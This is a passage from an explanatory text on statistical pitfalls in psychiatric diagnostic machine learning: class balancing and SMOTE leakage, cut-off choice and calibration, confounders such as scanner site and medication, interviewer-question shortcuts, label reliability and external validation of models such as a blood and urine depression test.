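1. Take one patient and find the five other patients with the most similar features.
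2. Choose one of those five at random.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the difference between the two patients by that number and add it to the first patient's values.
5. Repeat until the groups are equal.

If the first patient has values of 2.0 and 10 on two blood markers, the neighbour has 3.0 and 14, and the random number is 0.25, the synthetic patient has 2.25 and 11. Every synthetic patient's values lie on a straight line between those of two real patients.

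Class weights change the training error without adding or removing rows. With a weight of 9 for each patient and 1 for each control, a mistake on one patient adds as much to that error as the same mistake on nine controls. In logistic regression without a penalty, this gives the same model as including each patient's row nine times.

Class weights, undersampling and SMOTE add no data from new patients. SMOTE can also create invalid questionnaire answers, such as 2.4 on an item that allows only whole numbers. Birkenæs and colleagues found that the synthetic patients' answers sometimes did not match the distribution of real answers in the test set. For the general mental health questionnaire, balanced accuracy was 51% with SMOTE, 61% with class weights and 67% with undersampling.

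### SMOTE before the split

Researchers have to balance the training set after separating it from the test set. If they balance the whole dataset first, copies of the test patients end up in the training set.

Simple oversampling gives each of the 20 patients about nine identical rows. In five-fold cross-validation with a random split, each of the other eight copies of a test row has an 80% chance of being in the training set, and the chance that none of them is there is about three in a million. SMOTE produces near-copies instead, since a synthetic patient can lie very close to the real one it started from. Some synthetic patients in the test set also lie on a line between two real patients whose data trained the model.

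Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, measured the effect on pure noise. They simulated 1,000 people with ten features, made 10% of them "patients" at random and trained decision trees, using two-fold cross-validation:

| Method | AUC, balanced before the split | AUC, balanced inside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
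| Oversampling | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| SMOTE, five new cases per patient | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In datasets of 100 people, the errors were larger, at 0.40 for oversampling and 0.29 for SMOTE. In real gene data from 286 people with breast cancer, applying SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.91 for predicting relapse, while correctly applying it after the split gave 0.54.

Undersampling before the split changes the test set as well as the training set. In the simulation, it raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, from 0.17 to 0.50, even though the features were still noise. The score rose because the test set had as many patients as controls, so half of the positive results were correct by chance.

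A group of published studies appears to have made the mistake with SMOTE and similar methods. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues, 2020) examined 11 studies that predicted premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. All had used the same public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Seven reported AUCs, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 methods and came close to the published results only when they oversampled before splitting the data. When they oversampled inside the training set instead, the AUCs were 0.47 to 0.62.

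The same error can occur in depression research, particularly when one interview supplies many rows of data. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* (2026) therefore requires splitting the dataset by participant before creating any synthetic data.

### Moving the cut-off

Researchers usually turn to these methods because their model labels almost everyone healthy. Even a model that is as good as the features allow can do this. Suppose patients score one standard deviation higher than controls on average, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and 5% of the population is ill. A perfectly calibrated model then gives fewer than one patient in 100 a probability of illness above 50%, because very few people have features that make illness more likely than health.

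The problem is the cut-off. If the researchers lower it from 50% to 5%, the same model has a sensitivity and specificity of 69% each. Balancing the training set and keeping the cut-off at 50% should give about the same result, because a predicted probability of 50% in equal groups becomes 5% in this population after the odds correction.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, compared the two approaches in 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near the ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. With a 50% cut-off, logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Lowering the cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, brought sensitivity to about 70% and specificity to about 75%. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with the usual 50% cut-off gave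 nearly the same figures.

Setting the cut-off at the share of patients with the rarer diagnosis is convenient, but it is better to weigh the harm of a missed diagnosis against that of unnecessary treatment. A cut-off of 10% means that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Researchers should choose the cut-off by weighing these harms or by using the training data, not from results on the test data.

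### The case against balancing

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that imbalance is not a problem in itself. They simulated 24 situations, with 2,000 training sets in each, and trained logistic regressions with and without a ridge penalty. Balancing never improved the typical AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. It also made the predicted probabilities far too high. They measured this with the calibration intercept, which is the amount to add to every score to make the average prediction right:

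| Share with the outcome | Typical intercept after balancing | Shift expected from the odds formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.20 |
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.60 |

The last column suggests that most of this damage comes from the change in prevalence, which one subtraction can correct. Re-estimating the constant on the original training data returned the intercepts to almost zero. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* also proposes a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data, which generally improved their predictions.

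Such a correction fixes only part of the problem. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the predictions too extreme, as we would expect if a model treats 180 patient rows as 180 separate people when they come from only 20.

If nobody corrects the probabilities, patients can suffer. In the ovarian data, van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit of referring every woman above a cut-off t:

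net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of people

For models trained on balanced data, net benefit was negative at cut-offs of 30% and above, so by this measure referring nobody would have been better than following the models.

### The case for balancing

The strongest evidence in favour comes from models other than logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated training sets of 1,797 people with eight features, 2% of whom had the outcome. The typical AUCs in new data were:

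| Model | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost (a boosting method) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Balancing raised the support vector machine's AUC from 0.71 to 0.84, a large gain that moving the cut-off could not produce, because the AUC does not depend on the cut-off. But the balanced model only matched an ordinary logistic regression without balancing. The simulated groups differed mainly in their averages, which suits logistic regression, so balancing might help more where the true pattern is complicated.

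Balancing also caused a problem that adjusting the constant could not fix. With oversampling, XGBoost's scores were about four times as extreme as they should have been. The problem was smaller with undersampling, which, after recalibration, sometimes slightly improved support vector machines and random forests.

Vandewiele and colleagues also found that correct oversampling raised the AUC of all 11 methods they rebuilt, by 0.02 to 0.11. They cite a comparison on 104 other imbalanced datasets with average gains of 4 to 10%. However, the 11 results all come from the same 38 premature births, and seven of the AUCs without oversampling were below 0.5, so part of the gain may be a recovery from unusually low starting values.

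In psychiatry, undersampling did best in most of Birkenæs and colleagues' comparisons. But they paired undersampling with boosting, and SMOTE and class weights with support vector machines, so the advantage could come from boosting. They did not test a model trained without balancing and given a lower cut-off, and they had too few cases to check calibration.

Zhang-James and colleagues found that ADHD studies with balanced training groups reported higher accuracies in cross-validation, but they found no significant difference in held-out test sets. Most of the balanced studies that used k-fold cross-validation were small, which may explain the higher accuracies.

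### Ten clinical datasets in 2026

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on real patients so far. The team retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total, changing only the balance of the training set, and invited the original researchers to do the same with their own models. The methods included logistic regression, random forests, boosting and neural networks.

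The typical change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. In a model of undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, undersampling left the AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The undersampled model's probabilities were therefore much less accurate than giving everyone a probability of 4%, which would score about 0.04.

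Undersampling clearly improved the AUC in one case, raising it from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care patients. That dataset had 3.7 million measurements, so plenty remained after most were discarded.

Andersen and colleagues tested only complete balancing, and a milder version might do less harm. They did not thoroughly test whether recalibration would correct the probabilities. None of the ten datasets was psychiatric, and the smallest had 768 people, over a third of whom had the diagnosis. Andersen and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for datasets that are extremely small and highly imbalanced, as many in psychiatry are.

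Still, there is little reason to expect balancing to help in small datasets. The information that undersampling discards matters most when data are scarce, and SMOTE has fewer real patients to work from. The sensible default is to train on everyone, set the cut-off separately and correct the probabilities for the clinic's prevalence. Researchers who want to try balancing can treat it as a setting in nested cross-validation and include a logistic regression trained without balancing among the alternatives.

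Recruiting equal groups differs from balancing an existing dataset. If a team can afford to interview and scan 80 people, recruiting 40 patients and 40 controls gives an effective sample size of 80, while recruiting four patients and 76 controls gives about 15. Equal recruitment makes the best use of the money, provided that the team corrects the model's predicted probabilities afterwards.

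## Which patients and controls enter the training data

Researchers tend to recruit patients and controls who are easy to tell apart, and correcting for prevalence cannot fix this selection bias. The groups may also differ in ways other than the disorder itself, such as the scanner used or the medication taken.

### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

A typical case–control study of depression recruits its patients from a hospital, where the diagnosis is rarely in doubt, and its controls from volunteers who have never had a psychiatric disorder. Many teams also exclude patients with a second disorder. In practice, a doctor needs to know whether someone who sleeps badly and feels exhausted has depression, bipolar disorder, an anxiety disorder or a thyroid problem. Doctors seldom have to distinguish clear cases of depression from people with no psychiatric history.

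Sensitivity and specificity therefore change with the people who take the test, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. Suppose a model's score mostly measures how unwell a person is. It has a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and the cut-off is 1:

| | Study: severe cases and healthy volunteers | Clinic: everyone has symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with depression | 2.0 | 1.5 |
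| Average score without depression | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 69% |
| Specificity | 84% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.64 |

In the clinic, half the people without depression test positive because they are unwell for other reasons. No cut-off raises balanced accuracy above about 60%.

Outside psychiatry, the epidemiologist Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues compared 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests in 1999. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in patients divided by the odds in people without the disorder. This ratio was three times as high in studies that recruited patients and controls separately as in studies of a single clinical population. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a ratio of 16, and a third of that corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 70%.

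Psychiatric studies seldom test one model on both tasks. Chen and colleagues reviewed 476 brain-imaging studies, all of which compared patients with healthy controls because the review required it.

*Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its networks, trained on photographs of the retina, distinguished autistic from typically developing children with an AUC of 1.00. The same kind of network, trained to distinguish severe from milder autism, had an AUC of 0.74 when a clinician rated severity and 0.44 when a questionnaire was used. Grading severity is a different task from distinguishing autism from another disorder, and the severity models were trained on far fewer photographs. Even so, near-perfect separation of patients from healthy children is evidently a poor guide to how well similar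 models can distinguish patients from one another.

An external cohort of only healthy people does not solve the problem. In *Patterns of risk*, Popovic, Wertz and colleagues (2023) trained a model on brain scans of 15 healthy men and 14 men in a forensic hospital, all of whom had pedophilia and had sexually abused children. The model correctly classified nine of the 14 offenders and 13 of the 15 controls. They then tested it on 53 other healthy men, and it classified 50 (94%) correctly.

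A rule that classified everyone as healthy would have scored 100% on those 53 men. The test also doesn't show how often the model would wrongly flag other forensic patients or men with pedophilia who have never offended, the two groups an assessor would have to tell apart from offenders.

### When the scanner gives the diagnosis away

A confounder is a difference between the groups that predicts the label without being the disorder. Suppose two hospitals each scan 100 people:

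| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 80 | 20 |
| Site B | 20 | 80 |

Suppose site A scans 80 patients and 20 healthy controls, site B scans 20 patients and 80 healthy controls, and the two scanners produce slightly different images. A model can then classify people by scanner alone, labelling everyone at site A a patient and everyone at site B healthy. It classifies 160 of the 200 people correctly, so its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 80%, and its AUC is 0.80. Cross-validation gives the same figures if every fold contains people from both sites.

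Calculating balanced accuracy separately for each site exposes the fault, because the model assigns everyone at a site the same label and therefore scores 50%. Ordinary accuracy is 80% at both sites, so reporting it by site doesn't reveal the problem.

Suppose the scans also contain a real sign of the disorder, strong enough to give a balanced accuracy of 60% on its own. Combining it optimally with the scanner used still gives an accuracy of 80.0%, because the real sign is almost never strong enough to change the prediction based on the scanner. The reported accuracy is therefore the same whether the scans contain this weak signal or none.

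Confounding can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model has learned to label everyone scanned on site A's scanner as a patient. If site C uses the same scanner but scans 20 patients and 80 controls, the model will label all 100 as patients and be right about 20. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues cite work showing that site differences can raise or lower accuracy. Besides scanners, they list differences in participants' ages and in hospitals' exclusion criteria.

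A much smaller imbalance could explain some published results. If 62% of the people at site A were patients and 62% of those at site B were controls, a model could reach 62% accuracy just by identifying the scanner. That was the accuracy in the ENIGMA depression benchmark before its researchers adjusted for site.

### Medication, age, movement and recording conditions

Medication is the hardest confounder to remove, because most patients in psychiatric studies take psychiatric drugs and healthy volunteers don't. Suppose 90% of the patients take an antipsychotic and none of the controls do. A model that detects only the drug's effects would have a balanced accuracy of 95%. But it would miss nearly everyone who comes to a clinic for a first diagnosis, because they have not started treatment.

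Researchers can't match healthy controls to patients by medication use. They can instead recruit patients before treatment, or compare medicated patients with people who take the same drug for another condition. Popovic and colleagues' patients were unmedicated, so medication can't explain their result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully control for medication in the autistic children.

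Age matters because it strongly affects the body. If patients are ten years older than controls on average, and age has a standard deviation of ten years in both groups, age alone separates the groups with an AUC of 0.76. A model can use age without being given it. In the leakage experiments by Rosenblatt and colleagues, age predicted from brain connections had a correlation of 0.80 with actual age. With the same ten-year difference, a prediction that accurate within each group would still give an AUC of about 0.71.

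Head movement blurs brain scans and can make grey matter look thinner than it is. Children with ADHD move more in the scanner than other children, so a model can identify them by the blur. Restlessness is a symptom of ADHD, so the blur is a relevant clue, but it doesn't show a difference in the brain, and a video camera could measure restlessness more easily. Excluding everyone who moves a lot leaves the calmer patients, who are less typical of the disorder.

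If a team records patients in a ward and controls in a university laboratory, a speech model can learn to tell the groups apart by the echo of the room. It can also use differences in the microphone, the time of day or the software that saved the file. Papers usually omit most of these details, so readers can't check them.

### Depression from the interviewer's questions

In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, an animated character called Ellie asks the questions, and a person in another room chooses what she says from 191 fixed prompts. Some teams gave their models Ellie's lines along with the participant's to provide context for the answers.

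Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, asked what a model could do with Ellie's lines alone. They trained two kinds of text model on 107 interviews and tested them on 35 others, of which 12 were with depressed people. One was Longformer, a pretrained language network for long documents. The other was a graph network that relies on individual keywords. They reported F1 scores averaged over the two groups, and the number of people each model classified correctly follows from those scores:

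| Model | Text it received | Average F1 | Correct, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.72 | 26 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 30 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 30 |
| Graph network | Ellie | 0.88 | 31 |
| Both graph networks combined | Both | 0.90 | 32 |

Labeling every participant healthy would have been correct 23 times. Ellie's lines therefore contain considerable information about who is depressed. The participants' lines were not clearly worse, since the graph network's results from the two sets of lines differed by one person.

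The information comes from Ellie's follow-up questions. She may ask anyone about a past diagnosis, but she asks more about it only if the person says yes. When Burdisso and colleagues trained Longformer on the second half of Ellie's lines, where most of these follow-ups occur, it did as well as with the whole interview. Its F1 fell to 0.60 when they used the first half instead. In one interview they examined, the graph network did not use the question about a past depression diagnosis and relied on four follow-ups.

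The model has in effect learned to detect when a participant reported a history of mental illness. Such a history is a reasonable clue to current depression, but a screening tool is most useful for people who have not yet been diagnosed, and they would never trigger the follow-ups.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on more data in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. In DAIC-WOZ's official test set of 47 people, the advantage of the interviewer's lines mostly disappeared. Longformer scored 0.53 with the interviewer's lines and 0.68 with the participant's, while the graph network scored 0.62 and 0.59. Both graph network scores were 0.26 lower than on the 35 people the team had used to choose its settings. So the shortcut exists, but the score of 0.88 was high in large part because the team chose settings by their results on the same people.

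The largest effect was in ANDROIDS, a set of 116 Italian interviews. Longformer scored 0.98 on the interviewer's side of the conversation and 0.79 on the participant's. The human interviewers had been told to say as little as possible, and the depressed and healthy groups were similar in age, gender and education.

Watawana and colleagues attribute this to the interviewer's questions about family, work and the past week. ANDROIDS has no transcripts, so the team assumed the interviewer was speaking whenever the participant was not, and ran speech recognition on those stretches. They did the same for E-DAIC, and in one printed excerpt the interviewer's text includes "Thanks for watching!" Speech-recognition software is known to invent such phrases from silence or noise. The text attributed to the interviewer may therefore also reflect how long people paused or where they were recorded.

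Removing the interviewer's lines is sensible, and Watawana and colleagues recommend considering it, but part of the shortcut remains in the participant's answers about therapy.

### Autism from photographs of the retina

Kim and colleagues photographed the retinas of 479 autistic children and adolescents and 479 typically developing ones matched for age and sex. They put the photographs of both eyes of each participant in the same set, either training or test. In the test sets, the average AUC, sensitivity and specificity for distinguishing the two groups were all 1.00, and the accuracy was the same in four-year-olds.

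The psychiatry department recruited the autistic participants between April and October 2022, whereas the controls' photographs came from the eye department's files and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Most of these photographs had panels at the top and bottom showing the person's age, sex and examination date, so the team cropped a tenth of the image from each end.

Cropping removed the panels but not other traces of how the photographs were made. A camera's age, its flash and lens, and the software that exports and compresses the file all affect the rest of the image. A network can detect differences too faint for a person to see. When the team blacked out the least important 95% of each photograph, the AUC barely changed. They take this as evidence that the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is altered in autism. A difference in cameras would explain the result just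 as well, because it would show in every part of the image that remained.

The perfect score is a reason for doubt. Each test set had about 144 people. If each person's label had only a 3% chance of being wrong, there would be a 99% chance of at least one wrong label. A network that detected autism would then score below 100% because its prediction would not match the wrong label, whereas a network that detected the source of the photograph would still score 100%. The severity models compared autistic participants only with each other and did much worse, which also suggests that the perfect score came from detecting the source.

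The retina may still carry some sign of autism. Kim and colleagues cite studies that found thinner nerve fibres in autistic people, although a modest average difference would not normally separate 479 people from 479 others without error. They also argue that using one hospital controlled the photographic conditions, but one hospital can own several cameras over 15 years.

Two inexpensive tests could largely settle whether the model detects autism or the conditions of the photo session. The team could photograph new controls on the same camera and in the same weeks as new autistic children. They could also photograph children with ADHD in the psychiatry department and run the finished model on them. If it classified those children as autistic, it would probably be detecting the session conditions.

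Other developers have taken such results at face value. In Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD*, the tool's inventor says that telling autistic from neurotypical people is "not very difficult" because existing studies have come close to 100%. He adds that a useful tool has to tell disorders apart, which the article describes as much harder.

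### Diagnoses on which doctors disagree

People assign the diagnostic labels even in a perfectly recruited sample. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) sent written case descriptions to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random and gave a diagnosis from the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The doctors made 1,902 assessments.

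Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.48. It is defined as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The doctors disagreed 45% of the time, so an alpha of 0.48 implies that they would have disagreed about 87% of the time if they had answered at random in the same proportions.

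The doctors' answers matched the reference diagnoses that the researchers had set beforehand 66% of the time. Doctors did worst on schizophrenia and related disorders, often diagnosing obsessive–compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder instead.

A third is not a reliable estimate of the share of false labels in psychiatric datasets, because it comes from only nine cases and the doctors could not question the patient. Most research teams use a standard interview. Mistaking schizophrenia for bipolar disorder also does no harm to a study that only separates patients from healthy people. The errors matter most when a model has to tell disorders apart, which is what clinics need.

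Even standardised interviews can produce different diagnoses for the same person. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues pooled studies that interviewed the same people twice and found only moderate agreement, which varied considerably between disorders. Diagnoses also change over time, as when a first episode of depression turns out to be the start of bipolar disorder. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes a Danish population study in which the stability of first diagnoses varied widely and most changes came within five years.

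Random errors in the labels lower the measured accuracy. Suppose the groups are equal and a share e of the labels in each is wrong, for reasons unrelated to the features. Then

measured accuracy = 50% + (true accuracy − 50%) × (1 − 2e)

The same errors make training harder, because each labelled group contains some people from the other. The difference between the group averages shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, so detecting it takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many people:

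| Wrong labels | Measured, if truly 100% | If truly 80% | If truly 60% | People needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 60% | 1× |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 58% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 56% | 2.8× |

Unreliable labels can't explain why models do so badly at diagnosing depression from brain scans, because label errors only slightly lower a weak model's measured accuracy. If a model scored 56% and a fifth of the labels were wrong, its true accuracy would still be only 60%.

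Systematic errors in diagnosis can make a model look more accurate than it is, and Boberg and colleagues' results suggest that many errors are systematic. If interviewers label 20 of 100 patients with schizophrenia as having obsessive-compulsive disorder because those patients have prominent obsessions, a model that learns the same rule could have a measured accuracy of 100% while missing all 20.

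Researchers can reduce both kinds of error by having several experts review everything known about a patient and agree on a diagnosis, ideally after a year or two of follow-up. This is slow. An easier first step is to have two interviewers independently assess a random fifth of the sample and to publish how often they agreed. Simple clerical checks also help. Watawana and colleagues, for example, found several people in E-DAIC whose label contradicted their questionnaire score.

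### Where the participants live

A model can also learn patterns specific to patients in one part of the world. Chen and colleagues found that the 118,137 participants in their 476 studies came from only 32 countries. China had 14,869 participants, the United States 12,024 and Germany 4,330. None of the models had been trained on people in Africa.

They summarised this with a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality, and got 0.81. The coefficient would be 0 if every country supplied the same number of participants and close to 1 if one country supplied them all. An ordinary Gini coefficient would be at least 0.87, because 219 of the 251 countries and regions on their map supplied no participants, so their method must weight or count countries differently. Sampling was also uneven within countries, with coefficients of 0.47 across the provinces of China, 0.58 across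 American states and 0.87 for the United Kingdom.

Reported accuracies were higher in countries with more uneven sampling (correlation 0.60). Chen and colleagues suggest that narrow sampling inflates performance. The evidence is thin, because the correlation is based on few countries and had a one-sided p-value of 0.04. The correlation may also arise because countries with uneven sampling have smaller studies.

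They also compared studies that trained and tested models within one country, which averaged 82.7%, with studies that tested them in another country, which averaged 72.8%. The studies used different models for different disorders. Studies that tested on any independent sample averaged 72.7%, so the ten-point difference may come from testing outside the original sample, with little added by testing in another country.

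There are still good reasons to expect the models to lose some accuracy in African countries. Patients in a country with few psychiatrists may reach a hospital later and sicker, and speech models depend on language. Without African participants, nobody can say how large the loss would be.

### Four remedies compared

Consecutive recruitment does the most to make patients and controls comparable. The team enrols everyone referred to a clinic with a suspected disorder, in order of arrival, and takes the measurements before anyone knows the diagnosis. The people who turn out not to have the disorder serve as controls. They also have symptoms, and they are measured with the same scanner, in the same room and in the same season as the patients.

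The interview time needed depends on how many of those people have the disorder. If one in five does, the team has to enrol 200 people to find 40 patients, which takes 300 hours of diagnostic interviews at 90 minutes each. Interviewing 40 patients and 40 volunteers would take 120 hours. The larger sample also raises the effective sample size from 80 to 128. People with and without the disorder may still differ in age or medication, but those differences will resemble the ones in the clinic where doctors would use the model.

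Matching is easier. Researchers find a control of the same age and sex for each patient, or drop participants until the groups are similar. This balances only the variables they thought to match. The Italian interviews and the retinal photographs both came from groups matched on age and sex, but neither kind of matching could remove any effect of the interviewer or the camera.

A confounder-only baseline shows how much of a model's accuracy can be achieved without biological information about the disorder. Researchers train a second model only on site, age, sex, head movement and scan date, using the same folds. In the two-hospital example, this baseline scores 80%, so a brain model that scores 81% adds almost nothing. Burdisso and colleagues' models trained on Ellie's lines are a similar baseline. Such a baseline costs almost no money, and every diagnostic study could report one.

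Outsiders can run a similar check when they have only a model's scores and the participants' ages and diagnoses. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of medical images outside psychiatry, uses two statistics:

ρ = rank correlation between score and age, among people without the disease

D = AUC in everyone − AUC in people matched for age

If the AUC is 0.85 in everyone and 0.70 in matched people, D is 0.15, which is the part of the AUC that depended on the age gap. A high ρ is harder to interpret because it may mean that the model detects age, or that ageing and the disease change the same tissue.

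Harmonisation is meant to correct for scanner differences after the scans are done. Suppose that at the same two hospitals, the disorder lowers some brain measurement by 10 units. It then lowers the average by 8 units at site A, where 80% of the people are patients, and by 2 units at site B, where 20% are. If the researchers subtract each site's average without using the diagnoses, they remove the scanner difference, but also the 6-unit difference between the site averages that the disorder caused. Across both sites, patients and controls then differ by 6.4 units instead of 10. Using the diagnoses would preserve the full difference but risk leakage.

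Harmonisation could therefore have lowered accuracy in the ENIGMA benchmark by removing some signal as well as the shortcut. But Goya-Maldonado and colleagues add that all the benchmark's models performed close to chance on sites that had supplied no training data. This makes the loss of the shortcut the more likely explanation for most of the drop.

The baseline should be routine because it can expose a fault that the other three have missed. Harmonisation is the weakest of the four when the groups are badly unbalanced between sites, which is when researchers need it most.

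### Similar or varied patients

Researchers disagree about how much variety a training set should have. Kim and colleagues excluded autistic children with certain other conditions so that those conditions could not explain the result. They accept that the model may therefore apply to only some autistic people. Schnack and Kahn's model of brain differences also supports using narrow samples, because a pattern shared by similar patients is easier to find. Chen and colleagues argue for broader recruitment, because a model that works for one kind of patient in one city is of little use elsewhere.

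A narrow sample suits an early study to test whether there is any signal. But a diagnostic model should be trained on the range of people seen in the clinic, including patients with a second disorder and people whose symptoms have another cause, even if this lowers its measured accuracy.

Variation in the training data is harmful when it differs between patients and controls. If a study uses only two scanners but scans most patients on one and most controls on the other, a model can predict the diagnosis from differences between the scanners, which can invalidate the results. If a study uses ten scanners, with equal numbers of patients and controls on each, the scanner does not predict the diagnosis. The extra variation then only adds noise, which a larger sample can overcome.

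## Testing the model in external cohorts

Choosing comparable patients and controls removes known shortcuts, but researchers are still testing the model under the conditions in which they built it. An external test changes those conditions, but few teams run one. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* cites a review in which researchers attempted an external test for 13.7% of 153 mental-health applications. External tests also change the conditions to different degrees, so they can expose different faults.

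### What changes between training and testing

Each test in this table usually changes everything that the tests above it change, and something more:

| Test | What else is new | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same site | The people | Overfitting, leakage, choices made by results |
| A later period at the same site | Staff, laboratory kits, referrals | Measurements or patients that change over time |
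| A site or study left out of training | Scanner, protocol, local recruitment | Shortcuts that work only at the training sites |
| An independent cohort | The research team, often the country | Choices the original team made using all its data |
| A prospective study in the intended clinic | Comparison with people who have a suspected disorder | Unrealistic controls, unusable measurements, wrong probabilities |

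A model that relies on differences between scanners can pass the first two tests but should fail at a left-out site. If nearly all patients at every site take medication, a model that detects medication can pass at the left-out site too.

In leave-one-site-out testing, researchers with data from five sites train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every site. As in cross-validation, they redo every step of building the model in each round, and the result evaluates the training procedure rather than the final model.

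*Detecting schizophrenia at the level of the individual* describes a test of diagnostic models across five sites. At sites left out of training, models that used whole-brain images were 50% accurate, and models that used the connections between brain regions were 63 to 68% accurate. Both types were more accurate when trained and tested within the same site. The researchers had expected accuracy to drop at the left-out sites, because the sites used different scanners and recruitment criteria.

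### A blood and urine test for depression

One Dutch test for depression has gone through several of these stages. To develop it, van Buel, Meddens and colleagues (2019), in *Major depressive disorder is associated with changes in a cluster of serum*, measured 40 markers in 40 patients and 47 controls. (The later paper by Jentsch and colleagues gives the number of controls as 40.)

The method scores only unusually high or low values. If patients outnumber controls at one end of a marker's range, a person whose value falls there gets 1, 2 or 3 points, with more points for more extreme values. If controls outnumber patients there, the points are negative. The sum over all markers is the person's depression score.

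Van Buel and colleagues tried different cutoffs for discarding weak markers and kept those that gave the highest AUC. This left 17 markers and an AUC of 0.96 on the development data. When they shuffled the diagnoses and reapplied the method to all 40 markers, the AUC on the development data still averaged 0.80, although the method had only noise to fit. With the real diagnoses, it was 0.92. Almost none of the 10,000 shuffled datasets gave an AUC as high as the real one, so there was probably some signal.

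Jentsch and colleagues then took 34 markers, most of them chosen because they had done well before, and measured them in 160 patients and 120 controls from three research projects. They again adjusted the limits to raise the AUC, and then kept only the more informative end of each marker's range. To test the method on a left-out cohort, they rebuilt the model from the other two:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
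| 2019 study, development data | 0.96 |
| 2019 study, cross-validation | 0.88 |
| 2026 study, development data | 0.85 |
| 2026 study, cross-validation | 0.81 |
| 2026 study, left-out cohorts | 0.72, 0.67 and 0.62 |

Both cross-validated figures are too high because each team selected the markers using data from all participants before splitting the data. For the tests on left-out cohorts, the team repeated the selection without the test patients, and only seven of the full model's 19 markers contributed to the rebuilt models.

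Even those tests were not fully external, because only the patients were new to the model. One of the three projects had recruited no controls, so Jentsch and colleagues used the same pooled controls for training and testing in every round.

In the earlier example of 1,000 noise markers, patients and controls differed by an average of 0.52 standard deviations on the 50 selected markers, and half of that difference came from chance values among the controls. Testing the model on new patients and the old controls would therefore leave a difference of about 0.26 per marker, which is enough for an AUC of 0.90 from pure noise. Jentsch and colleagues had far fewer markers and more people, so the bias in their study should be much smaller, but their AUCs of 0.62 to 0.72 would probably be lower with new controls.

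The spread in AUC between the three cohorts may be chance, since the cohorts average about 53 patients and each AUC has a standard error of nearly 0.05. The drop from 0.81 is too large and too consistent to be chance. Differences in urine collection may have contributed to the drop, since one project collected urine over 24 hours and the others in the early morning.

Jentsch and colleagues write that their panel is more accurate than general practitioners, who recognise about 50% of patients with depression and have a specificity of 81%, giving a balanced accuracy of 66%. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUCs in the left-out cohorts correspond to balanced accuracies of 59 to 66% at best, so the claim depends on the cross-validated result. General practitioners also have the harder task, because their patients without depression often have other complaints. According to figures that Jentsch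 and colleagues cite, the PHQ-9, a nine-question form, has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 89%.

They acknowledge that a true external test would enrol people with suspected depression whose data had not contributed to the model. However, they propose to fix the markers and limits after that test. They should fix both beforehand, as with any locked test set.

### Five antipsychotic trials

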